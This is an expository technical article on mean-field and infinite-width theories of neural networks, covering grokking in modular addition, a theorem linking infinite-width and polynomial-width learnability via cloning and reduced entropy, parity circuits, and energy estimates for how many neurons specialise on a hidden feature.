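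*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed the process in a two-layer network with p = 23, trained on three quarters of the 529 possible pairs. After about 2,200 steps the network had memorised the training pairs. It also got a held-out pair (a, b) right if its mirror image (b, a) was in the training set, but failed on the other held-out pairs. At this point each neuron already had a leading frequency, mixed with remnants of others. Weight decay then shrank the remnants while the leading frequency kept growing, and the test loss fell sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay alone slowly removed what was left of them.

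*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) considers a related theory of the delay the most promising. In this theory, training changes from lazy to rich, meaning that the network first behaves like a fixed-kernel method and only later learns features.

### A cost curve with two valleys

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) study a Bayesian network. Such a network has no training time, so they look for an abrupt change as the noise in the posterior falls. Their network has one hidden layer of N = 1,000 neurons that square their inputs, with separate incoming weights for a and b. The modulus is p = 401, and the data are all 160,801 pairs in the addition table. As in van Meegen and Sompolinsky's theory, the neurons are independent draws from one distribution, coupled only through the error of the whole network.

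They write a neuron's weights for a as a sum of waves with amplitudes $w_k$, and its weights for b as a sum with amplitudes $v_k$. The probability of a set of weights is proportional to $e^{-S}$, where, before one further penalty,

$$S=p\sum_k\Big[\tfrac12\big(|w_k|^2+|v_k|^2\big)-u\,r^2\,|w_k|^2|v_k|^2\Big],\qquad u=\frac{2\sigma_a^2p^2}{N\sigma^4}$$

Here r is the fraction of the target that the network does not yet produce, $\sigma^2$ is the noise, and $\sigma_a^2$ sets the prior size of the outgoing weights. The first term favours small weights. The second favours neurons with the same frequency in both sets of weights, because the product of a wave in a and a wave in b contains a wave in a + b only if their frequencies match.

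The reward grows faster than the cost, so Rubin and colleagues add a penalty on the sixth power of each amplitude to stop the weights growing without limit. At the best solutions $|w_k|$ and $|v_k|$ are equal. If x stands for their square in suitable units, the cost of one frequency is proportional to

$$x-g\,x^2+x^3$$

where g is proportional to $u\,r^2$. For small g the curve has its only minimum at x = 0, and the weights fluctuate around zero in a bell curve. A second valley appears near x = 0.6 once g passes about 1.7. At g = 1.9 it is still 0.09 higher than the first, and at g = 2.1 it is 0.11 lower. The true cost is this curve multiplied by at least p = 401, so the first difference makes the outer valley at least e³⁶ times less probable than the centre, and the second reverses the preference even more strongly.

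Physicists call such a change a first-order phase transition. The minimum jumps to a distant valley, much as density drops abruptly when water boils. In a continuous transition, the single valley would instead move gradually away from zero. The neuron distribution changes from a single bell curve centred on zero to a mixture that includes peaks away from zero. The function being minimised depends only on the amplitudes of the waves, so their phases (where they start) remain random.

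The switch is also partly self-limiting. As weights move to the outer valley, the network begins to produce the correct answers, so r falls, and g falls with it. The two valleys therefore stay almost equally deep over a range of noise, with some weights in each. Rubin and colleagues liken the switched weights to droplets forming in a vapour. In their numerical solution, this mixed phase begins at a noise of about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, when almost no weights remain at the centre. Over that range r falls from 1 to 0.7. At the end of it, the average output has only 30 percent of its target size but already peaks at the right answer.

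Before the transition, the network is effectively a Gaussian process, and Rubin and colleagues show why this fails to generalise. Its fixed kernel gives equal weight to 160,000 wave patterns in a and b, although the target uses only the 400 in which the two frequencies match. A method with such a kernel needs on the order of p² examples, which is the entire addition table, so no unseen examples are left to generalise to.

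### How much trained networks confirm

Vaintrob and Greenspan claim more for this work than the 2023 paper supports. They present it as the success of mean-field theory that interpretability researchers should know about, call it a complete explanation of the modular addition network, "experimentally verified to extremely high precision", and say that it predicts the fraction of the data at which grokking happens.

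Rubin and colleagues' curves for modular addition are solutions of their theory's equations. They compare the theory quantitatively with trained networks on a different task, learning a cubic function of one hidden direction. They trained 200 networks at each of several sizes, and the standard setup had 700 neurons and 3,000 examples in 150 dimensions. The measured distribution of neurons matched the theory on both sides of the transition, more closely for larger networks. For modular addition they make a qualitative check, noting that their waves agree with earlier experiments by Andrey Gromov.

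The modular calculation does not predict a data fraction either. It uses every pair in the table, so it has no held-out examples, and it varies the noise instead. Rubin and colleagues say that their approximation removes the difference between training and test performance that defines grokking. In the cubic task, less noise has the same effect as more data because the equations depend only on the ratio of noise to data, but this does not give a threshold for a partly filled addition table. They did observe delayed generalisation in the cubic task, with 600 examples. Among networks with 2,800, 1,400 and 700 neurons, the narrowest showed a sharp late drop in test loss during 7 million training steps.

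Researchers still dispute whether grokking in ordinary training is a phase transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) lists Rubin and colleagues' first-order account alongside a rival account that compares grokking to the slow relaxation of a glass. It argues that a delay followed by a sharp change does not establish a particular type of transition, and proposes testing how the change sharpens as the system grows.

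### Is the mechanism free?

According to Vaintrob and Greenspan, if Nanda's interpretation had never existed, we would get the modular addition algorithm "for free" from a mean-field analysis of the infinite-width model. The history cannot settle this, because Rubin and colleagues cite Nanda's work and took their version of the task from Gromov, who had already written down a cosine solution for a two-layer network. A better test is to ask what each step of Rubin and colleagues' derivation requires.

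The waves come from a symmetry of the addition table. Adding 1 to both a and the answer turns one correct line into another, and the same holds for b. The kernel of a network trained on the whole table must be unchanged by these shifts, and waves are the patterns that a shift only multiplies by a constant. This argument requires knowing that the task is addition, but not looking inside a trained network.

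Even that knowledge may be unnecessary. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives good evidence that one can derive the Fourier waves without first seeing the circuit. For each value of a, the method tabulates how often each b occurs with each answer in the training data. For modular addition, each of these tables is a shift, and all the tables have the same eigenvectors, the Fourier waves. Early in training from small weights, these tables dominate the gradient, so each frequency grows separately from the others. A training set with 80 percent of the pairs and some random labels gives the same equations with a weaker signal and some sampling error. The method also predicted the frequency that appears when a network learns XOR instead of addition.

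In He and colleagues' trained network, each of the 512 neurons has a single frequency, but this is not true of the distribution that Rubin and colleagues solve for. Their sixth-power penalty, which they chose to keep the calculation tractable, acts on each frequency separately, so each of a neuron's 200 frequencies switches on independently of the others. Midway through the mixed phase, a typical neuron would have many of these frequencies, and by the end nearly all.

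A more natural penalty, such as one on the sixth power of the individual weights, would probably correct this. That penalty is about six times smaller for a neuron whose weights form one wave than for a neuron with many waves and the same total size. Rubin and colleagues report qualitatively similar results for such a penalty, but they relied on a further approximation.

They also average over the outgoing weights, so the connection from a neuron to its answers disappears from the final formula. One more step recovers it. Given a neuron's incoming weights, its expected outgoing weight to answer c is proportional to the neuron's total activation on the pairs whose sum is c, apart from a constant. Suppose the neuron has one frequency k, with phase $\phi$ in its weights for a and $\psi$ in its weights for b. Summing the squared activations over those pairs gives an outgoing weight proportional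 to

$$\cos(2\pi kc/p+\phi+\psi)$$

The phases add as the numbers do, which the circuit requires. So the theory yields the trigonometric method, but whether each neuron has a single frequency depends on the choice of penalty.

### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda's transformer and the two-layer network may also use different versions of the method. Zhong and colleagues distinguished two versions in 2023, and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains the difference. Both place a and b on a circle. A "clock" network multiplies their coordinates to get the point at the sum of the two angles, as described above. A "pizza" network adds the two points as vectors. The sum points halfway between them, so its direction still depends on a + b, but its length is proportional to $|\cos(\pi k(a-b)/p)|$. With p = 23 and k = 1, the vectors for two numbers that differ by 11 nearly cancel,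 so the network has to rely on other frequencies for that pair.

Which version of the circuit a two-layer network uses depends on whether each neuron has the same weights for a and b. In the network of He and colleagues, each neuron does, and its contribution is multiplied by the square of the pizza factor. They prove that the wrong answers 2a and 2b get extra score when the activations are squared, every frequency is present and the phases are spread evenly. For 15 + 12 with p = 23, the correct answer 4 scores 10.5, the wrong answers 7 and 1 score 4.75, and all the others score −1, up to a common scale.

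In Rubin and colleagues' network, each neuron has separate weights for a and b, with independent phases. Averaging over many such neurons cancels the terms that depend on a − b and leaves only a + b − c, as in a clock. The neuron distribution therefore shows which version a two-layer network uses, through the relation between a neuron's two phases. But it contains no attention heads, so it cannot reproduce how a transformer carries out either version. Vaintrob and Greenspan acknowledge in a footnote that the mean-field and transformer mechanisms differ in this respect, and say that one can modify either setting to use either mechanism.

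The clock and pizza versions look alike in a coarser description. In a pizza transformer with p = 59, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examined neurons with a frequency of 15. If such a neuron responds strongly to a, it also responds strongly to a + 4 and a − 4, because its wave repeats about every 3.93 numbers. Clock networks show the same pattern. In both kinds of network, groups of neurons with different spacings together single out the answer.

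### Which frequencies win

Multiplying every number in the addition table by 2, modulo p, gives another correct addition table but changes the frequencies of the waves. If p is prime, multiplications like this can turn any frequency into any other. So no frequency has an advantage in Rubin and colleagues' theory, which is why the infinitely wide network contains every frequency at once, in equal amounts. Yuandong Tian's mean-field calculation of training, as summarised by He and colleagues, has the same outcome, with all frequencies approaching full strength while mismatched combinations die away.

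Some trained networks also use every frequency. He and colleagues found all 11 in their network of 512 neurons. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that in two-layer networks trained on every pair, each neuron has one frequency and the neurons are spread nearly evenly over all frequencies. Nanda's transformer used only a few, and *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that its networks at p = 31 also rely on a small set, judging by their accuracy after chosen frequencies were removed or kept.

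Chance alone cannot explain the small sets of frequencies. If 200 neurons each picked one of the 15 frequencies at p = 31 at random, a given frequency would be missing in about one network in a million. A small set also doesn't make better use of the neurons. With 128 neurons at a fixed scale and p = 23, He et al. measured a loss of 1.64 when the network used one frequency and less than 10⁻¹⁴ when it used all 11.

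Weight decay is a plausible cause of the small sets of frequencies. Wang and colleagues show that under weight decay, a neuron shrinks to zero unless its best frequency grows fast enough. In their experiments most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew mostly concentrated on one frequency each. If only 20 neurons survived at p = 31 and each picked one of the 15 frequencies at random, about four frequencies would be left out on average. If this conjecture is right, the small sets result from having few active neurons, and the effect would disappear in the infinite-width limit.

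There is a more detailed theory of which frequency wins inside a single neuron. A neuron starts with random weights, which contain every frequency in small amounts. He and colleagues derive how the incoming amplitude $\alpha$ and outgoing amplitude $\beta$ of each frequency grow early in training, for squared activations and small starting weights:

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=p\,\alpha^2\cos D$$

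D is the mismatch between the outgoing phase and twice the incoming phase, and training drives it towards zero. Frequencies that start large and well aligned grow fastest, and the growth accelerates. If two frequencies are perfectly aligned and one starts 20 percent larger, these equations make the larger one infinite by the time the smaller has grown sixfold. In a real network the growth stops once the output becomes large, but by then one frequency dominates. He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies start with equal amplitudes, the one with the smallest initial mismatch wins.

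One can therefore predict a particular neuron's frequency by putting its actual starting weights into the equations, because the neurons do not affect one another at this stage. If we know only that the starting weights are random, the same equations give equal odds for every frequency. The proof assumes training on the complete addition table and covers only early training, so it does not show which frequencies survive weight decay in a network that groks.

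For a narrow network, the even spread is an average over training runs. At p = 31, a histogram of neurons pooled from many networks, each using its own few frequencies, could look like that of one infinitely wide network that uses all 15. The pooled distribution would describe the method correctly, but it would not show that neurons in the same network share a small set of frequencies. Someone who wanted to disable the circuit in one of those networks would still have to find out which frequencies that network uses.

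## Boolean circuits in networks of infinite width

The modular addition circuit needs only one hidden layer. The independence objection is harder to answer for circuits in which one layer uses the results of another. A mean-field theory treats the neurons of a layer as independent draws from a distribution, so it isn't obvious how one of them could rely on particular results from the layer below.

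In 2026 Vaintrob replied that neurons are independent only given a structure that the whole layer shares, and that this structure can encode a circuit. Vaintrob and Greenspan compare a neuron to a neighbourhood bakery. The bakery responds to prices and rents across the economy and has almost no effect on them by itself, although the economy consists of such businesses. Bakeries that never deal with one another can still coordinate, because they all respond to the same prices.

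### Neurons with jobs

In Vaintrob's simplified picture, every neuron has a job from a finite list. The weight between two neurons in adjacent layers is a random number whose distribution depends only on their jobs. The list can be long, but its length depends on the training data and doesn't grow with the width.

As an example, take the product of four inputs, each +1 or −1, which computer scientists call the parity or XOR of four bits. One can compute it in two steps, as $(x_1x_2)(x_3x_4)$. In the first hidden layer, four types of ReLU neuron detect the four sign patterns of $x_1$ and $x_2$, as in the four-group solution for a single product, and four more types do the same for $x_3$ and $x_4$. Each type has activation 2 on its own pattern and 0 on the others. Four types in the second hidden layer then detect the sign patterns of the two products, using the weights

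$$W=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1&-1&1&1&-1&-1\\-1&-1&1&1&-1&-1&1&1\\1&1&-1&-1&-1&-1&1&1\\-1&-1&1&1&1&1&-1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns are the eight types in the first layer, with the patterns of each pair in the order (+,+), (−,−), (+,−), (−,+). The rows are the four types in the second layer, in the same order. The output is an average over the second layer with outgoing weights +2, +2, −2 and −2.

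On the input (+1, −1, −1, −1), the active first-layer types are those in the third and sixth columns. They give the rows preactivations of 0, 0, −2 and 2, so only the type in the last row is active. The output is ¼ × (−2) × 2 = −1, the correct product.

Now suppose the first layer has 800 neurons and the second 400, and we draw each neuron's job at random, independently of the others. Each weight is the matrix entry for the two neurons' jobs, divided by 100. About 100 neurons in the first layer will have each job, give or take nine, so a preactivation that should be 2 will typically be off by about 0.12. With a hundred times as many neurons, and the matrix entries divided by 10,000 instead of 100, the deviation falls to 0.012. Although the neurons' jobs are independent, the network computes a two-step circuit because the matrix specifies the wiring.

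DMFT has the same structure, since the learned part of a weight depends only on the histories of the two neurons it connects, and a neuron's job is a coarse label for its history.

The example also shows what "independent given a shared structure" means. A network could equally well pair $x_1$ with $x_3$, or with $x_4$. Suppose each trained network uses one of the three pairings, chosen at random. If we find one neuron that reads $x_1$ and $x_2$, we know that no neuron in that layer reads $x_1$ and $x_3$, so across networks the neurons are not independent. Once we know the pairing, though, learning what one neuron computes doesn't help us predict what another computes.

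Physicists call each self-consistent solution of this kind a vacuum. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) explain in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* that the infinite-width limit is in general a mixture of vacua, and that the neurons are independent only within each one. For this task, the limit need not have a separate vacuum for each pairing. A wide layer could use all three pairings at once, just as the infinitely wide modular addition network uses every frequency.

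Gradient descent can also produce specialized neurons. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) studies a two-layer ReLU network that has to learn whether the first two of its d Gaussian input coordinates have the same sign. Early in training, when the output is small, the neurons evolve almost independently and gather into four blocks. The sign of a neuron's outgoing weight and the initial direction of its incoming weights determine which block it joins.

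Neurons in the same block later grow at different rates, so Braun and Imaizumi follow the average strength of each block and show that the four averages stay nearly balanced. A neuron's job in this network therefore fixes the direction of its weights but not their size. The number of examples needed is proportional to d times a power of log d. This fits the staircase result that a network cannot learn a lone product from a number of examples proportional to d. The extra logarithmic factor gives the weights time to grow from their small starting values.

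The guarantee on the loss is weak because many inputs lie very close to the boundary between the classes. The bound falls as $1/\sqrt{\log\log d}$, so increasing $d$ from a thousand to a million lowers it by only about 14 percent. The network also has only one hidden layer, so the result supports the idea of jobs but does not test the wiring between hidden layers.

### Copying a small network into a wide one

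The jobs picture suggests a way to turn a small network into a wide one that computes the same function. Vaintrob and Hänni call this cloning. In the parity example, cloning replaces each neuron with 100 copies and divides the weights between the two hidden layers by 100. Each entry of the 4 × 8 matrix becomes a block of 10,000 equal entries in a 400 × 800 matrix, and ½ becomes 0.005.

A neuron in the second layer now receives 100 identical activations where it used to receive one, and 100 × 0.005 = ½, so its preactivation is the same as before. The output now averages 400 neurons instead of four, with the same outgoing weights, so it doesn't change either. The sum of the squared entries also stays the same, at 32 × 0.25 = 8 in the small matrix and 320,000 × 0.000025 = 8 in the large one. Weight penalties and Gaussian priors penalize squared weights, so this sum is a natural measure of how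 heavily they penalize the wiring.

The networks that Vaintrob and Hänni study already divide each sum in a hidden layer by $\sqrt N$. Cloning therefore divides the entries only by $\sqrt{100}=10$, and the network's scaling supplies the other factor of 10. In these units the sum of squares grows a hundredfold, as does the number of neurons, so the sum per neuron stays constant.

### The cost per neuron

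Vaintrob and Hänni use a cost per neuron to measure how complex a function is. Draw all the weights of a network of width N at random from the prior, and consider the probability that it happens to compute a target y with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$. As the width grows, this probability falls roughly as $e^{-Ns}$. The rate s is the reduced entropy:

$$s_\infty(y,\varepsilon)=\limsup_{N\to\infty}\;-\frac1N\log \pi_N(L\le\varepsilon)$$

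Here $\pi_N$ is the prior probability and L is the squared error averaged over all inputs.

The cloned parity network shows why such a rate exists. A neuron in the second layer has 800 incoming weights, but the first layer contains only eight groups of identical neurons, so the neuron's preactivation depends only on eight sums of those weights. Each sum, scaled to have a standard normal prior, needs to be close to +1.41 or −1.41. If the first layer is exact, an error of 0.1 in each sum changes the output by at most about 0.2. Under the prior, each sum is within 0.1 of its target with a probability of about 0.03, so all eight are with a probability of about $e^{-28}$.

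The probability that all 400 neurons come out right is only about $e^{-28\times400}$, but the negative log-probability per neuron is 28 at any width. The first layer and the outgoing weights add further terms. Other ways of computing the product can only lower the reduced entropy.

Every function of d bits has a finite reduced entropy, because a network with about $2^d$ neurons can memorise the correct output for every input, and one can clone that network too. The important question is whether the reduced entropy grows exponentially with d or only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of d. For d = 100, d³ is a million and $2^d$ is about 10³⁰.

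### Learnable at one width, learnable at the other

The main theorem covers fully connected networks of a fixed depth with Gaussian priors, $1/\sqrt N$ scaling in the hidden layers and 1/N scaling at the output. There is one target for each number of bits d, and all input strings are equally likely. To learn a target means to draw a network from the posterior given random examples, and to have its average squared error on all inputs go to zero as d grows. Vaintrob and Hänni prove that the following conditions are equivalent:

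- Infinitely wide networks learn the targets from polynomially many examples.
- Networks of some polynomial width learn the targets from polynomially many examples.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the targets with an error that goes to zero.
- The reduced entropy of the targets grows polynomially with d.

Taking the width to infinity therefore doesn't change which targets these networks can learn from a reasonable number of examples. This guarantee doesn't extend to the lazy limit, where the kernel is fixed. Fixed-kernel methods need more than polynomially many examples to learn parities, which small networks can compute.

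This is a strong answer to the independence objection, as far as the objection concerns what the theory can represent. If a small network of the given depth computes a target through cooperation between layers, a distribution of conditionally independent neurons can compute it too, and Bayesian learning will find such a distribution.

### Sampling neurons back out

Cloning turns a small network into a wide one. To go the other way, Vaintrob and Hänni sample polynomially many neurons from the infinite network and build a small network from them. This would be routine if the neurons computed only a few different functions, as in the parity example, but the data could also push each neuron slightly in a huge number of directions. With 100 bits, a neuron's preactivation is a function on about 10³⁰ inputs.

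The proof uses the layer's kernel to sort these directions. Each eigenvector of the kernel is a pattern over the inputs, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the layer's activations follow that pattern. Because no activation exceeds 1 in size, the eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so at most 100 of them can be 0.01 or larger, however many inputs there are. Vaintrob and Hänni call the directions above such a cutoff active and those below it lazy. The small network reproduces what the sampled neurons have learned along the active directions, while the proof replaces the learned values along the lazy ones with fresh noise drawn from the prior.

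The noise is necessary because the lazy part of a neuron can be large. For example, some neurons have an activation that jumps from 0 to 1 when the preactivation passes zero. If their active part is 0.5 and their lazy part is random with a standard deviation of 1, about 69 percent of them are on, whereas all of them would be on without the lazy part.

But training has little effect on the distribution of the lazy part. Let $\lambda_0$ be the cutoff, and let $c$ measure how strongly the data influence a neuron in the lazy directions. Replacing the learned lazy part with noise then changes the average activation at any one input by at most $\sqrt{\lambda_0}\,c$. If the reduced entropy is polynomial, $c$ is too, so a cutoff that shrinks as some power of $1/d$ makes this change negligible and keeps the number of active directions polynomial.

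This bound is the same for every input, so the small network agrees with the infinite one at every input and not only on average. This doesn't require an enormous number of neurons. Suppose that each neuron contributes between −1 and 1 to an average. With about 1,100 independent neurons, the average at one particular input is within 0.1 of its limit with 99 percent probability. About 15,000 neurons are enough to have the same confidence for all $2^{100}$ inputs at once, because the chance of a large error at one input falls exponentially with the number of neurons. But if the infinite network gives wrong answers on a few inputs, the small one gives the same wrong answers.

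Subsampling also explains why an infinitely wide network generalises from few examples. Every network likely under the posterior is close to a small one, and the small networks form a fixed collection with polynomially many parameters. With enough examples relative to that number, it is unlikely that any network in the collection fits the examples but fails elsewhere.

The converse uses memorisation. A network with on the order of n neurons can memorise n examples, and cloning it shows that random networks of width N fit those examples with probability at least $e^{-N\,\mathrm{poly}(n,d)}$. If n examples are enough for learning, a good share of the networks that fit them also compute the target, so the prior probability of computing the target can't be much lower than that of fitting the examples.

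The theorem only compares infinite width with polynomial width. For widths in between, the proof would also need an assumption about how much averages over neurons fluctuate, which Vaintrob and Hänni leave to a companion paper.

### Examples are not computing time

The theorem concerns the number of examples and does not bound the computing time needed to sample from the posterior. As the forum post *basics of bayesian learning* notes, Bayesian inference is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

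For parities, this gap is very wide. In a comment on *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, a forum post presenting the result, a reader asked whether it implies that a stack of tens of layers with widths in the thousands could learn the parity of 1,000 bits. Hänni answered yes for Bayesian learning and no for gradient descent. The difficulty for gradient descent is clearest when the network must also learn which bits count. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so a network that computes the parity of the wrong subset of bits does no better than chance, even if that subset is almost right.

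Gradient-trained mean-field networks also fall short of the best methods on easier Boolean targets. *Learning sparse Boolean functions* (2022), the abstract of a talk on the staircase results, reports that statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages, outperform two-layer mean-field networks.

In the same discussion as Hänni's answer, Vaintrob describes a version of parity that gradient descent can learn in practice. The network has to output every intermediate product in a binary tree. For four bits, these are $x_1x_2$, $x_3x_4$ and the full product, as in the worked example. Kernel methods still need exponential time or exponentially many examples to learn it.

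Vaintrob also reports early experiments by a collaborator. With 8 bits, the first layer already learned something about the full product. With 16 bits, the network first learned the 4-bit and 8-bit products in early layers and then combined them. According to the independence objection, the theory cannot capture this kind of layered cooperation. However, the networks' behaviour settled only slowly as the width grew, and Vaintrob's comment includes no measurements.

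Commenters on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* disagree about how far Bayesian results carry over to trained networks. One expects posterior probabilities to determine, to a significant degree, where gradient descent ends up. Another says gradient descent is meaningfully different from Bayesian inference. Parity supports the second view, at least for targets that give no partial signal. The tree version suggests that gradient descent and Bayesian inference may agree more closely when the training data provide a signal for intermediate steps.

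### One function, two circuits

The exponents in the theorem's polynomial bounds grow with depth. For example, if the bound on the number of neurons were 1,000 raised to the number of layers, it would be a billion for three layers and 10³⁰ for ten. Vaintrob and Hänni don't claim that their constants are practical. Vaintrob and Greenspan expect mean-field theory to work best for shallow models, or for shallow mechanisms inside deep ones.

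The fixed depth also excludes the circuit in the worked example once the number of bits grows. Multiplying in pairs takes $\log_2 d$ steps, or ten for 1,000 bits, so no fixed number of layers is enough for every d. Parity still satisfies the theorem, because a network with one hidden layer can compute it by counting. For four bits, let $s_k$ be the activation of a neuron that switches from 0 to 1 when at least k of the inputs are +1. Then

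$$x_1x_2x_3x_4=1-2s_1+2s_2-2s_3+2s_4$$

Each additional +1 among the inputs flips the sign of the sum. For 1,000 bits the same construction needs about 1,000 neurons.

The counting network and the two-step network give the same output on all 16 inputs. Every hidden neuron in the counting network receives all four bits, whereas each first-layer neuron in the two-step network receives only two. Two networks can therefore give the same output on every input and use different circuits.

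The small network in Vaintrob and Hänni's proof gets its active directions from the infinite one because they build it from sampled neurons. But a small network trained separately isn't built this way, and the theorem guarantees only that it can learn the same targets. An interpretability researcher who knew the circuit in the infinite network would still have to check whether the trained network uses it.

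Vaintrob and Hänni are also cautious about the link to circuits in computer science. Up to rounding, a network of polynomial width is a Boolean circuit of polynomial size, which suggests that networks can learn exactly what small circuits can compute. They offer this idea only as motivation, because their constructions do not preserve depth, and depth distinguishes many classes of circuits.

The theorem also requires a bounded activation function, which excludes ReLU. This condition is meant to prevent a few specialised neurons from doing a computation alone, since a random sample of neurons would probably miss them.

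## Networks in which a few neurons carry the feature

The few-neurons objection concerns a group of M neurons in a layer of N. The share M/N goes to zero as the layer widens, so the group has no weight in the limiting distribution. Vaintrob and Hänni rule out such neurons with their bounded activation function.

With 1/N scaling, the output is the average of the neurons' contributions, so a group of M neurons can change it by at most M/N times the group's largest contribution. If no contribution exceeds 1, deleting twelve special neurons from a layer of a million changes the output by at most 0.000012. The limit omits these neurons, but the output hardly depends on them. For the twelve to produce an output of 1 by themselves, each would have to contribute about 83,000, and this number would have to grow in proportion to the width. The limiting distribution would then give the wrong output,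 because an average over it leaves out the 1 that the group adds at every width.

Under standard $1/\sqrt N$ scaling, a small group can have a large effect on the output without such extreme neurons. In a layer of a million neurons the factor is 0.001, so a thousand neurons that each contribute 1 to the sum produce an output of 1, although they are only 0.1 percent of the layer.

### The cost of a specialised neuron

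In *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025) estimate the number of specialised neurons without solving for the neuron distribution. Like Vaintrob and Hänni, they ask how likely a network drawn at random from the prior is to produce the target. The energy E is minus the logarithm of that probability. Each training example can raise the odds of the successful networks by only a limited factor, so the number of examples needed is at least proportional to E. They compare a few patterns that would let a random network produce the target, and assume that the trained network uses the one with the lowest energy.

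Their main example is a network with one hidden layer and the activation function erf, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Each input has d Gaussian coordinates. The target is the third Hermite polynomial, $(z^3-3z)/\sqrt6$, where z is the input's coordinate along one hidden direction.

The simplest pattern is a Gaussian process, in which every neuron keeps its random weights. There are on the order of d³ cubic terms in d coordinates, and a random layer spreads its output thinly over them, so the energy is about d³. In Gaussian feature learning, the neurons' weights still follow a bell curve, but its variance along the hidden direction is D times larger. This adds about D to the energy for each of the N neurons and lowers the d³ term to (d/D)³.

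The remaining pattern for this network is specialisation, in which M neurons align with the hidden direction and the others stay random. Under the prior, a neuron's weight along any given direction is typically about $1/\sqrt d$. A neuron that responds fully to the feature needs a weight of about 1, which has a probability of about $e^{-d/2}$. The negative log prior probability of M such neurons is therefore of order $Md$.

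They must also produce the output. Their activations are at most 1, so M of them need outgoing weights of about 1/M each, while a typical outgoing weight under the prior is $1/\sqrt N$. Measured in units of the prior variance, the squares of these weights add up to $M\times N/M^2=N/M$. The total is

$$E(M)=Md+\frac{N}{M}$$

A small group needs large outgoing weights, and a large group needs many improbable sets of incoming weights. The energy is lowest when $d=N/M^2$, which gives

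$$M=\sqrt{N/d},\qquad E=2\sqrt{Nd}$$

With d = 100 and N = 10,000, ten neurons specialise, or 0.1 percent of the layer, and the energy is 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000. With a million neurons, 100 specialise, or 0.01 percent, and the energy is 20,000. A network that learns no features has an energy of d³ = 1,000,000 at either width, so it needs far more examples.

As the layer widens, the specialised neurons' weights along the feature and their outgoing weights both stay at about $\sqrt d$ times the typical size, which is ten times in this example. In the layer of 10,000, deleting one of the ten specialised neurons removes about a tenth of their combined contribution to the output. A random sample of 100 neurons would include none of the ten about 90 percent of the time.

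The infinite-width limit still describes an infinitely wide network correctly. Specialisation has the lower energy only while $\sqrt{Nd}$ is below $d^3$, or roughly while $N$ is below $d^5$. For $d = 100$, that is ten billion neurons in one layer. Wider layers would return to the lazy limit, but any layer likely to be trained on this problem is far narrower. Under standard scaling, the few-neurons objection is therefore correct about practical networks, because they rely on specialised neurons that the limiting distribution does not contain.

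### The same calculation with mean-field scaling

Mean-field scaling divides the output by another factor of $\sqrt N$. An outgoing contribution of a given size then costs N times as much, and the energy becomes

$$E(M)=Md+\frac{N^2}{M},\qquad M=\frac{N}{\sqrt d}$$

The share of specialised neurons is now $1/\sqrt d$ at any width, so for d = 100 a tenth of the layer specialises. The neuron distribution keeps this tenth as a separate group, and deleting one of the 1,000 specialised neurons in a layer of 10,000 hardly affects the output.

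For d = 100 and N = 10,000, with the best choice of D or M and constant factors left out, the energies are approximately:

| Pattern | Standard scaling | Energy | Mean-field scaling | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | d³ | 1,000,000 | Nd³ | 10,000,000,000 |
| Gaussian feature learning | ND + (d/D)³ | 55,000 | ND + N(d/D)³ | 550,000 |
| Specialisation | Md + N/M | 2,000 | Md + N²/M | 200,000 |

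Under mean-field scaling, all three energies grow in proportion to N, so widening the layer never makes the Gaussian process the best pattern. The energy per neuron for specialisation is about $2\sqrt d$, which grows only polynomially with d. It plays the same role as the reduced entropy in Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem.

The table also shows that the mean-field network needs about 100 times as many examples as the standard-scaling network if both tolerate the same error on the training data. Rubin and colleagues note this advantage of standard scaling, but warn that their bound can be uninformative under mean-field scaling, where a network may fit its training examples without learning the target.

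### Counting specialised neurons

Rubin and colleagues tested the estimates by training networks with noisy gradient descent. For the cubic target they trained 300 erf networks with 40 inputs, 40 hidden neurons and 1,600 examples. The distribution of the neurons' weights along the hidden direction closely matched a more exact calculation that uses only the prior. When they increased d and N together, the number of examples needed grew in proportion to d, as $\sqrt{Nd}$ predicts. However, they counted the target as learned at an alignment of only 0.1, on a scale where 1 means that the output contains the target at full strength.

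They then kept d and the number of examples fixed, widened the layer, and counted the neurons whose weight along the hidden direction was more than three times the typical random size. The count grew in proportion to $\sqrt{N/d}$. This is the most direct evidence for the scaling law, though the threshold is imperfect. If the weights simply followed a bell curve, about 0.3 percent of neurons would exceed the threshold by chance. In a layer of 1,000, that is about three neurons, compared with a $\sqrt{N/d}$ of five. But the number of these chance cases would grow in proportion to N, not $\sqrt{N}$.

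A network with two hidden layers can use a pattern that involves every neuron. Rubin and colleagues call it magnetization, after the slight common alignment of the atoms in a magnet. A few neurons in the first layer specialise on the hidden direction, and every neuron in the second layer shifts its preactivation slightly towards the cubic target or away from it. If the layers have $N_1$ and $N_2$ neurons, $M_1$ first-layer neurons specialise, and each second-layer neuron shifts by $\sqrt{\beta/N_2}$, the energy is

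$$E=M_1d+\frac{N_1\beta}{M_1}+\frac{N_2}{\beta}$$

The middle term is the penalty on the weights that carry the feature from the specialised neurons to the whole second layer. With d = 100, $N_1=100$ and $N_2=10{,}000$, the best values are about five specialised neurons in the first layer and a shift of about 0.05 in the second. Preactivations are typically about 1, so this shift is too small to notice in a single neuron. The 10,000 shifts add up in the output because each neuron's outgoing weight has the same sign as its shift. The circuit therefore depends on a handful of neurons in the first layer and on an average over the whole second layer.

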